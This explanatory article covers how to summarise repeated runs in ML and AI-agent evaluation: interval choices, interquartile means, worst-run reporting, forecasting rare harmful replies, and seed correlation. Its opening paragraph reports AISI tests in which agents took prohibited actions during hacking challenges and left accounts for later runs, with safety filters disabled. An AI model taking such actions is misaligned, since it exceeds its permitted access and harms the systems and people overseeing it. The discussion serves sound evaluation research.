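One run could also have affected later ones, because agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Axios reports that the 19 actions were all tied to "a few connected behaviors". AISI's web page describes one hacking challenge and the technical report mentions two, so the 122 runs provide little information about how these agents behave on other tasks. AISI had also enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safety filters, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

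Testers can sometimes forecast rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear. If a language model has a 0.1% chance of giving a particular harmful reply, a tester with access to its token probabilities can calculate that chance directly, whereas seeing the reply at least once with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a bad response to each prompt in a test, then used the highest values to predict the highest probability in a larger set of prompts. Their forecasts worked for sets up to about 1,000 times as large. Extending this method to agents is harder because harmful actions can take many forms over a long task.

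### Choosing a summary

Yuan and Zobel (2025) say in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* that many papers that train models with several seeds report only the average score, but they don't count these papers. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the test settings that developers used for 21 reasoning models on the AIME. Eight of the models were tested on fewer than ten answers per problem, and three of those on only one.

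Repeated runs are useful only if the summary preserves the information they provide. The table compares several summaries for two invented training methods. Method X is usually better but fails badly in one run out of eight.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (%) | 30, 90, 90, 90, 91, 91, 91, 92 | 86, 87, 87, 88, 88, 89, 89, 90 |
| Mean and 95% interval | 83.1 (65.2 to 101.1) | 88.0 (86.9 to 89.1) |
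| Interquartile mean | 90.5 | 88.0 |
| Chance of beating the other method | 85% | 15% |
| Worst run | 30 | 86 |

The mean favors Y, and it is the right summary if the harm from errors adds up. However, the interval for X extends above 100%, which shows that a bell curve fits X's scores badly. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean for reinforcement learning. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme runs can't dominate a comparison. It works well for estimating typical performance from a few runs, but it hides failures like X's.

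Bouthillier and colleagues recommend reporting the chance that one method beats the other in a single run. They accept an improvement if the confidence interval for that chance lies entirely above 50% and extends above 75%. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a 75% chance means the methods' average scores differ by about one standard deviation.

In their simulations, comparing one run of each method produced false improvements about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real ones. Another common rule is to average many runs and require a gap as large as a typical published improvement, which was about two standard deviations. With 50 runs, this rule produced false improvements less than 5% of the time but missed about 90% of real ones. The recommended rule produced false improvements about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real ones. However, it counts how often a method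 wins and ignores the size of each win or loss, so it could favor X despite the collapse.

Reporting the worst run reveals the collapse, but the worst score tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so a system would look worse if it were tested more. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the worst of ten runs is typically 2.3 points below the average, and the worst of 100 is 3.8 points below.

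A fixed minimum standard avoids this problem. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose setting such minimums before testing an agent. They would report each measure separately and deny approval to any agent that failed a safety minimum, however well it performed on average. The number of runs still matters, because an agent with no prohibited actions in 300 trials has met a limit of 1% but not a limit of zero.

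Publishing every score lets readers calculate the summary they need. This is useful when scores vary widely between runs, as they did when Yuan and Zobel trained each model with 100 seeds. They measured F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, and its standard deviation exceeded 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases with transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Researchers have claimed improvements from differences below 0.02. Resampling the test examples usually gave a standard deviation of about 0.015 or less, so the choice of test examples can't explain most of the variation. The training settings may have contributed, since Yuan and Zobel used one untuned learning rate for several models.

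### Cost, single training runs and fixed seeds

The main objection to repeated runs is that ten of them take about ten times as much compute as one. Pairing the results requires no extra runs when both models have answered the same questions. Wang also suggests that benchmark builders measure the noise once, across many models, and publish the measurements for others to use.

For training, Bouthillier and colleagues found a cheaper way to repeat experiments. Repeating everything 100 times, including the search for good settings, took 1,070 hours of computing. Searching once and reusing those settings for 100 training runs took 21 hours. The drawback is that the runs share any bias in the chosen settings, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the variance of the average of k runs is

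σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρσ²

With ρ = 0.1, 100 runs are only as informative as about nine independent ones, and no number of runs can be as informative as more than ten. Varying more sources of randomness reduces ρ. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied everything except the settings, 100 runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. When they varied only the initial weights, which was the usual practice, 100 runs were equivalent to at most about two.

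The largest models are too expensive to train even twice, but a user who wants to know how well a finished model works doesn't need a second training run. Repeated answers to the same questions measure the model's prediction noise, and the variation in scores across test questions provides an estimate of its data noise. Retraining is needed to test whether the training method would produce a better model again. Developers can retrain smaller models instead, but this provides only indirect evidence because the variance between runs can change with the size of the model and the data set.

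*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) recommends varying the seed and other settings, then using a statistical model to separate the resulting variance from differences between test examples. Others argue that researchers should fix the seed so that anyone can reproduce the result exactly, but Hagmann, Meier and Riezler reply that this restricts the conclusion to one training configuration and one test set.

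An ordinary significance test doesn't make a comparison of two single training runs reliable either. Jarmak cites an experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared individual runs of identical systems and found significant differences in up to 26% of cases, instead of the expected 5%. The test results were correct that the two trained models differed, but the same training method had produced both.
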